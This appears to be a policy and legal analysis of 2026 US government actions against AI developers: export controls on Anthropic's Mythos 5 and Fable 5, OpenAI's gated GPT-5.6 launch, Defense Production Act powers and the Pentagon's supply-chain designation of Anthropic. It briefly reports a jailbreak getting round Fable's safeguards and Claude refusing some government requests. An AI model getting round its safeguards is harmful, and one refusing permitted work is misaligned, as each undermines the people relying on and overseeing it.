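On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. The company offered Fable to the general public but limited Mythos to a few customers because of its hacking ability. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

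At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

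Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, but gave no facts to support it. Sacks, who had already left his White House post, gave the fullest public defence. Rozenshtein (2026) relays his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

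Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. In its account, the user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Sacks was defending his former colleagues. The government did not publish the assessment that might have settled the matter.

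### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, including organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. Fable, the more restricted model, stayed offline, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about who the users were. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirement again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

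He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm, DW reports. That condition passes the test for a legitimate demand because it reduces the danger officials had cited. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That wording could give officials a say over later models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a phrase broad enough to cover much more than hacking.

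### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 series on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. Press accounts describe greater government control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". About 20 partners took part at first.

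The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile users got the models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, The Information reported. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) confirms that the two discussed the model on 24 June.

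OpenAI was already consulting the administration before the letter to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its cooperation. But it had not expected to need officials' approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It complied, while saying publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

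The public release followed on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the changes made the models safer or merely satisfied the officials.

### Legal grounds and court review

| Step | Who decided | Legal basis | Reason given | Route to a court |
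|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing, 2 June | Trump | The president's general authority | Cybersecurity, in a published order | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Restriction on Mythos and Fable, 12 June | Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, in a private letter | Narrow, though a customer sued |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Two White House offices, with pressure from Lutnick | None cited | Time to look for threats, according to press reports | Little to challenge, because OpenAI agreed |
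| End of the restriction, 30 June | Lutnick | The same export powers | A new evaluation of the diversion risk | No developer had a reason to sue |

The weakest point in the government's legal case is the premise that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 said remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Lutnick also applied the regulation he cited to every foreign national, although it concerns military intelligence services in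 particular countries, such as China and Russia.

Commerce could reply that access to Fable amounts to handing over the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on Fable's answers (a process called distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this, because the same rules do not treat a foreigner's access to finished software inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce and thinks answers useful for building cyberweapons might themselves be controlled technology. That would support a ban on such answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

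Courts have little room to decide the question because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. A challenger can mainly claim only that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can now argue that a judge has nothing left to decide.

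Congress got some answers about the decision. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and who would decide when to restore access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, testified in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. S&P Global reports that he said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a telephone call. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

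### What 18 days cost

Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate was over $47 billion. The stop lasted 18 days, from the letter of 12 June to its withdrawal. The share of revenue that the company lost during that time is not public, so it has to be an assumption:

> Lost revenue = $47 billion × 18/365 × share of revenue lost

| Assumed share of revenue lost | Loss over 18 days | Loss for each further week |
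|---|---|---|
| 5% | $116 million | $45 million |
| 10% | $232 million | $90 million |
| 25% | $579 million | $225 million |

The lower shares are more plausible. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the estimate leaves out customers who signed with a competitor and never came back, and any damage to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. The lost profit was also smaller than the lost revenue, because the company saved the cost of running the models.

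Under the bargaining model, at 10%, Anthropic would have gained from any concession that cost less than $90 million for each week the concession took off the stop. Lutnick had already refused consent, so the company didn't have to guess whether he would.

The interventions also shifted business between competitors. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 throughout the 18 days when Anthropic's best models were offline. For eight days in July, Anthropic could sell Fable again while OpenAI's newest models were still in limited preview. A rule that applied to both companies at once would have distorted competition less.

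### Safety check or discretionary permission

There are good reasons to see the interventions as a working check on dangerous technology. Anthropic itself had restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Mayer Brown is critical of the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A published rule takes months to write, and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick acted within three days of the release, eased the restriction in stages and ended it in less than three weeks. The administration let both companies sell the best models to the public by mid-July, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted to keep them for itself.

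Other facts fit that reading less well. Officials had helped test Fable and had reportedly approved it. Rozenshtein cites reports that they had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if Fable's abilities were the danger. Trump refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for a British exemption, according to Gizmodo, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the restriction.

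The evidence best fits the view that officials had a genuine security concern and far too much discretion in handling it. Lutnick may have acted in good faith, but an official with a worse motive could have sent the same letter without first publishing evidence, consulting other departments or persuading a judge. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a fair process set out in statute.

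The framework is also less voluntary in practice than it was on 2 June. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may still decline a review, but officials could respond with an export order.

Neither intervention did much to restrain the developers' own leaders. The letter barred foreigners, so Anthropic's American executives and engineers could lawfully keep using Mythos inside the company. For a few days, Mythos was available outside Anthropic only to organisations on Lutnick's list, and for nearly two weeks officials reportedly approved each customer for GPT-5.6. These restrictions were brief and had a plausible security purpose, but they let the government choose who had exclusive access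 to the most capable models.

### The rules after June

In mid-October 2026 no federal law required a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the executive order's voluntary review remained the official route. Because the administration kept the framework private, most developers could not read the standards they might have to meet. Lutnick had withdrawn his June letter without giving up the legal theory behind it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish the technical thresholds that trigger controls and apply them to every developer.

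On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth among the members, and Sacks as an outside participant.

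The Force has 120 days to produce a report, which makes it due in February 2027. Its charter reportedly covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties, the dangers of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require developers to report security breaches. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

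The Force can recommend a release veto but does not appear to hold one. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that would let the Force make companies follow even the voluntary accord they had signed in September. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has nevertheless told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The Force's findings will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

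## Emergency powers as a lever that needs no share

In June 2026, officials used export law to stop Anthropic from supplying two of its models. Less than four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply a model on the military's terms. The government can use the Act without owning any share of a company.

President Truman signed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. It had seven parts, called titles. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including those for requisitioning property and setting prices and wages. The three that remain let a president command production (Title I), pay for it (Title III) and gather information about it (Title VII).

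### Title I: priority orders and allocation

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, a president can require a company to perform a government contract before anyone else's. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that federal agencies use this power regularly, including for software. An AI developer would have to serve the government first, with the same product that other customers buy.

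Even this modest power could slow a developer down. For example, a training run that needs a whole data centre for 100 days would be delayed if a priority order took 40% of the data centre for the first 50.

> Delay = share of capacity taken × length of the order = 40% × 50 days = 20 days

That is slightly longer than the 18 days for which export controls covered Mythos and Fable.

Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it does not want, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since.

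The president's power to allocate facilities could plausibly cover data centres, in which case it could work as a veto on training. The president would first have to find that a developer's computing capacity was scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out this test. AI chips are scarce enough that a president could probably make this finding.

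An order for a model would go roughly like this:

1. The president, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, signs the order.
2. The developer may reject it if it asks for something the company does not supply, or if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override both grounds.
3. If the developer accepts, it has to put the order ahead of other work. Section 707 of the act protects it from damages claims by customers who have to wait.
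4. If it wilfully refuses an order that it has to accept, a court can impose a fine of up to $10,000, a prison sentence of up to a year, or both.

The $10,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Anthropic takes in that much about every seven seconds, at a revenue rate of $47 billion a year. But executives will not want to risk prison, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which it can sometimes get within days.

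A judge could decide whether the Defense Production Act authorises the order and whether the order violates the Constitution. A developer would have more room to argue than Anthropic had in June, because the act lacks export law's broad exemption from judicial review. But Title I applies whenever the president "deems" an order necessary or appropriate for national defence, and judges rarely question a president's judgment on that. As with US Steel, the company would also find it easier to challenge a department's decision than the president's.

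### Title III: money for production

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies whose output it considers essential to defence. For purchases and subsidies under section 303, the president must sign a determination that the conditions for them are met. A developer can decline the money without penalty. If it accepts, it must follow the contract, and a court hearing a dispute would mostly be interpreting the contract's terms.

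These payments can still lead to state ownership. In July 2025 the rare earths miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, enough to make the department its largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the section does not explicitly authorise buying shares. A government could buy a stake in an AI developer in the same way and write a veto into the terms. The developer would have to agree, but the Intel deal shows how officials can get agreement from a company that needs their money.

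Congress has tried to control the larger deals. Section 303 spending above $50 million to address an industrial shortfall requires an act of Congress, unless the president waives the requirement because of a national emergency or a severe shortage. Trump invoked the waiver in each of the energy determinations he signed in April 2026. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for activities under the Defense Production Act in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion that Congress has provided since 2020.

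### Title VII: information and voluntary agreements

Title VII lets the president demand whatever information he needs to administer the act. The government must keep most of it confidential, and a company that refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000. A court could review whether the questions fall within the act's purposes, a fairly easy test for the government to pass.

President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but the order gave officials no right to stop anything developers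 reported.

Still, this reporting requirement was closer than a golden share to what a government needs to catch misuse inside a developer. Officials would have known about a very large training run while there was still time to ask questions. Although the reports would probably not have exposed a secret loyalty, and a chief executive could have avoided them by staying below the threshold, investigators could have used them to decide where to look.

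Republicans attacked the reporting duty as overreach, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress, because the duty depended on the president's decision to ask for reports. A president who wanted a friendly developer to work unobserved could likewise stop asking. A reporting duty written into statute would be harder to remove.

Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements with each other under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Frontier developers could use such an agreement to slow down together, which might otherwise look like a cartel. The attorney general first has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies face no penalty for staying out.

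### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the company refused, it could lose its contract, and officials also raised the possibility of designating it a supply-chain risk or issuing an order under the Defense Production Act, according to Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

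Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein calls an enormous escalation from Biden's request for information. Officials could have demanded that Anthropic supply the existing model without the restrictions in its contract, or retrain the model so that it no longer refused the restricted uses.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because an order under Title I would have implied that national defence required Anthropic's technology, while the designation would have implied that the technology endangered national security. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, but an official who bars agencies from using a product will struggle to persuade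 a judge that the country cannot do without it.

Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). There is no public sign that he issued an order under the Defense Production Act.

This kind of threat can work even if it is unlawful. Baker observes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" for the government. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth only needed Anthropic to find the threat credible. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic with less support. But Anthropic had held to its two limits since it entered the defence market, so giving them up would have hurt the company, and it had reason to doubt that an order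 would survive in court. A developer with weaker convictions or less money for lawyers might have given in.

### Whether the act can change a product

The dispute over contract terms depends on what Anthropic sells. The government could argue that Claude without the usage limits is the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. If so, the president could set the conditions of sale under the allocation power. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it offers nobody a version without them, so the government would be demanding a new product. The regulation that normally lets a company reject an order for something it does not supply would lend this argument some support.

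Lawyers who commented on the threat disagreed about who would win:

- Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government on contract terms. He regards forced retraining as much harder to defend.
- Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expects the government to lose. He told Grantham-Philips that officials had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service, or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.
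- Bullock thinks neither side has a "slam dunk".

Dodge's point about history is weaker than it first appears, because presidents have rarely used the allocation power and there are few precedents for either side. The wording of the act matters more, and Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about contract terms.

The act's wording helps Anthropic on retraining. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the act lets the government force a company to make things it does not ordinarily supply. He disagrees, because Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court recently took a similar approach to large claims of executive power when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item,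 and a retrained model might count as one.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general procedural law. But Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to change its model's values violates the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about how algorithms select content are protected expression, but did not settle whether training a model is.

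The answer matters beyond Anthropic's contract because a president who could order a developer to remove a model's safeguards against assisting mass surveillance would be partway to the obedient AI workforce that Forethought describes. A golden share with the usual consent rights would not let him demand this directly.

### Youngstown and the limit on seizure

In April 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running during a labour dispute. He feared a strike would cut off supplies for the Korean War. The companies sued at once, and on 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman.

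The Defense Production Act contained a requisition power at the time, but Truman had not used it. His lawyers told the Court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse the following year.

Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Applied to an AI developer, this gives different answers for different orders:

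| Order | What Congress has done | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to an existing model | Clearly authorised it in Title I | Strong |
| Use of a model without contract limits | Authorised allocation "upon such conditions" as the president thinks fit | Disputed |
| Retraining of a model | Mentioned development, but not products a company does not make | Weak |
| Seizure of a developer or its weights | Let the requisition power lapse in 1953 | Very weak |

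An allocation order could have nearly the same effect as a seizure without being called one. If a president assigned all of a developer's computing capacity to the Pentagon, its managers would keep their jobs but control very little of the company's work. *Youngstown* does not settle how far allocation can go, since Truman did not rely on that power. The Constitution would still require compensation if the order amounted to taking the company's property.

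### An act that expires on 11 December

Congress has to keep renewing most of the act and has done so at least 53 times. Recent renewals have been short. After the act lapsed in October 2025, Congress extended it in November to 30 January 2026, and in December to 30 September 2026.

Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that defence production is among the programmes it extends. The Senate's draft, the Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026 and makes no other change to the act. In early December, Congress still had not agreed on spending for the rest of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion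 Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The White House had already sent requests for another stopgap bill, which could carry another short extension.

A more ambitious bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the act to 30 September 2031 and change several of the powers described above. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would:

- allow priority orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency
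- raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000
- prevent the government from using the act to acquire 15% or more of a company's shares, and require it to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible
- bar financial support for companies in which the president, the vice-president or certain relatives hold 20% or more of any class of shares.

The emergency requirement is weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies himself. The rule on family holdings addresses the more obvious temptation of personal profit. But the changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes would not settle whether the government can demand that a company supply a product it does not make.

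In June Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding the reform to the annual defence policy bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's prospects as uncertain after the November elections. If the bill fails, the next Congress, which Democrats will control, could attach its own conditions to a long renewal.

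The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions of the act that never expire. They include the provision on voluntary agreements and section 721, the power over foreign takeovers that Trump used to obtain the US Steel share. If the rest of the act lapsed on 11 December, he could no longer use Title I to threaten a developer, but he could still demand a golden share from a foreign company that wanted to buy a developer.

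### What a golden share would add

A golden share may seem to add very little if a president can already allocate a developer's computing capacity, demand its records and order it to serve the Pentagon. The comparison below uses US Steel's share as the model.

| | Defense Production Act | Golden share |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Products, capacity and information that defence needs, at almost any company | The listed acts of one company |
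| Holder | The president, who can delegate most of the powers | Whoever the charter names |
| Speed | An order can take effect quickly, but a judge may suspend it | Immediate, because the company cannot act without consent |
| Duration | Until 11 December 2026 for most powers, unless Congress renews them | As long as the charter provides |
| Judicial review | The company can argue that the act does not authorise the order | Difficult, because the company accepted the share |

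The argument is right about products. Title I is much more useful than a right to block mergers to a president who wants to use a model, and he would still have Title I if he were refused a golden share. Campaigners who worry about executive power should probably care more about whether the act is renewed than about a share that nobody yet holds in a frontier developer.

But emergency powers do not generally cover the decisions that an ownership veto does. Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act give a president no general right to stop a developer from merging with an American rival or moving its headquarters abroad, so he would need another law to block either. A golden share could let him block both without connecting his refusal to national defence.

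A share would also survive changes that weaken the act. Congress can narrow Title I or let it lapse, as it did in autumn 2025, and the president then has to bargain to restore it. Congress cannot as easily remove a share from a company's charter. A developer that receives a doubtful order under Title I can go to court, as the steel companies did in 1952, but one that has accepted a golden share has already agreed to ask for consent.

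Emergency powers are more dangerous when combined with a golden share. Suppose a president uses them to order a developer to supply a model without usage limits. The developer could threaten to move its research abroad or close the data centre that runs the model. But if the golden share covers relocation and closures, the developer needs the president's consent to do either, and he could refuse in order to keep the company subject to his orders.

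A share that covered only sales to foreign buyers would add much less to his power. It would prevent a foreign takeover of a developer, which Title I does not do, but the company could still close a data centre or cancel a project while it fought an order in court.

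## When a developer refuses: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government retaliated mainly as a customer, by dropping Anthropic's products and telling other companies to do the same. It held no golden share in the company and had no right to block its funding or its choice of directors, so the dispute gives a fairly good measure of how much a refusal harms a developer when officials have no ownership veto.

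### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the military had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force. In July 2025 the department added a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

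That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A supplier is well placed to judge its product's reliability but has no special authority on surveillance law. However, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection if the law has gaps.

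Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to a court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

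At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. At 3:47pm the next day, just over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so.

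Hegseth then posted that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". But the negotiations had not ended. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

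### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws, and each has its own definition of a supply-chain risk.

Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that hostile powers might tamper with military technology. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered.

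The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Hegseth also found an urgent national security interest and relied on that finding to act before hearing from Anthropic.

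If a supplier secretly adds code that lets a foreign spy switch off a weapon, both laws apply. If a supplier openly sells software that refuses certain tasks, the first law does not apply, and the second applies only if "manipulate" includes changes made openly and in good faith.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the second law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

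| Measure | What it barred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | The California court found unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and the military's contractors, suppliers or partners | The California court struck it down, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
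| Designation under section 3252 | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | The California court struck it down |
| Designation under section 4713 | Claude in the department's systems, and contractors' use of Anthropic's products in its work | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin suspended the first three measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the measures anyway.

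Much of the evidence came from Hegseth's own post, in which he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that the contract dispute alone would have led to the designation. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in place for years without anyone calling them a security risk.

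She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond first. A hearing would probably have helped, because Michael's memo relied on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each replacement before using it. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received Hegseth's formal determination on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

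By the time of the judgment, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was by then arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also ignored the law's safeguards. He stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but discussed none, and all six of his notices to Congress left out the required explanation.

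Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and she did not order it to buy Claude. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

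Anthropic lost its other case on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

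The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the argument about the overseas operation had left officials unsure what it would do in the next operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought prompt notice afterwards, with a chance to contest the decision, satisfied due process. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

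Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. That is reasonable on the statutes, since only one requires an adversary. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, in the same dispute, so it would be odd if he had meant one as punishment for speech and the other as a response to a contract term.

The majority's evidence about refusals is also weaker than it appears. Lin's judgment describes one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained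 the model and could in theory supply updates. Every frontier developer trains its models and supplies new versions, so this reasoning could apply to all of them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

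### The request for a rehearing

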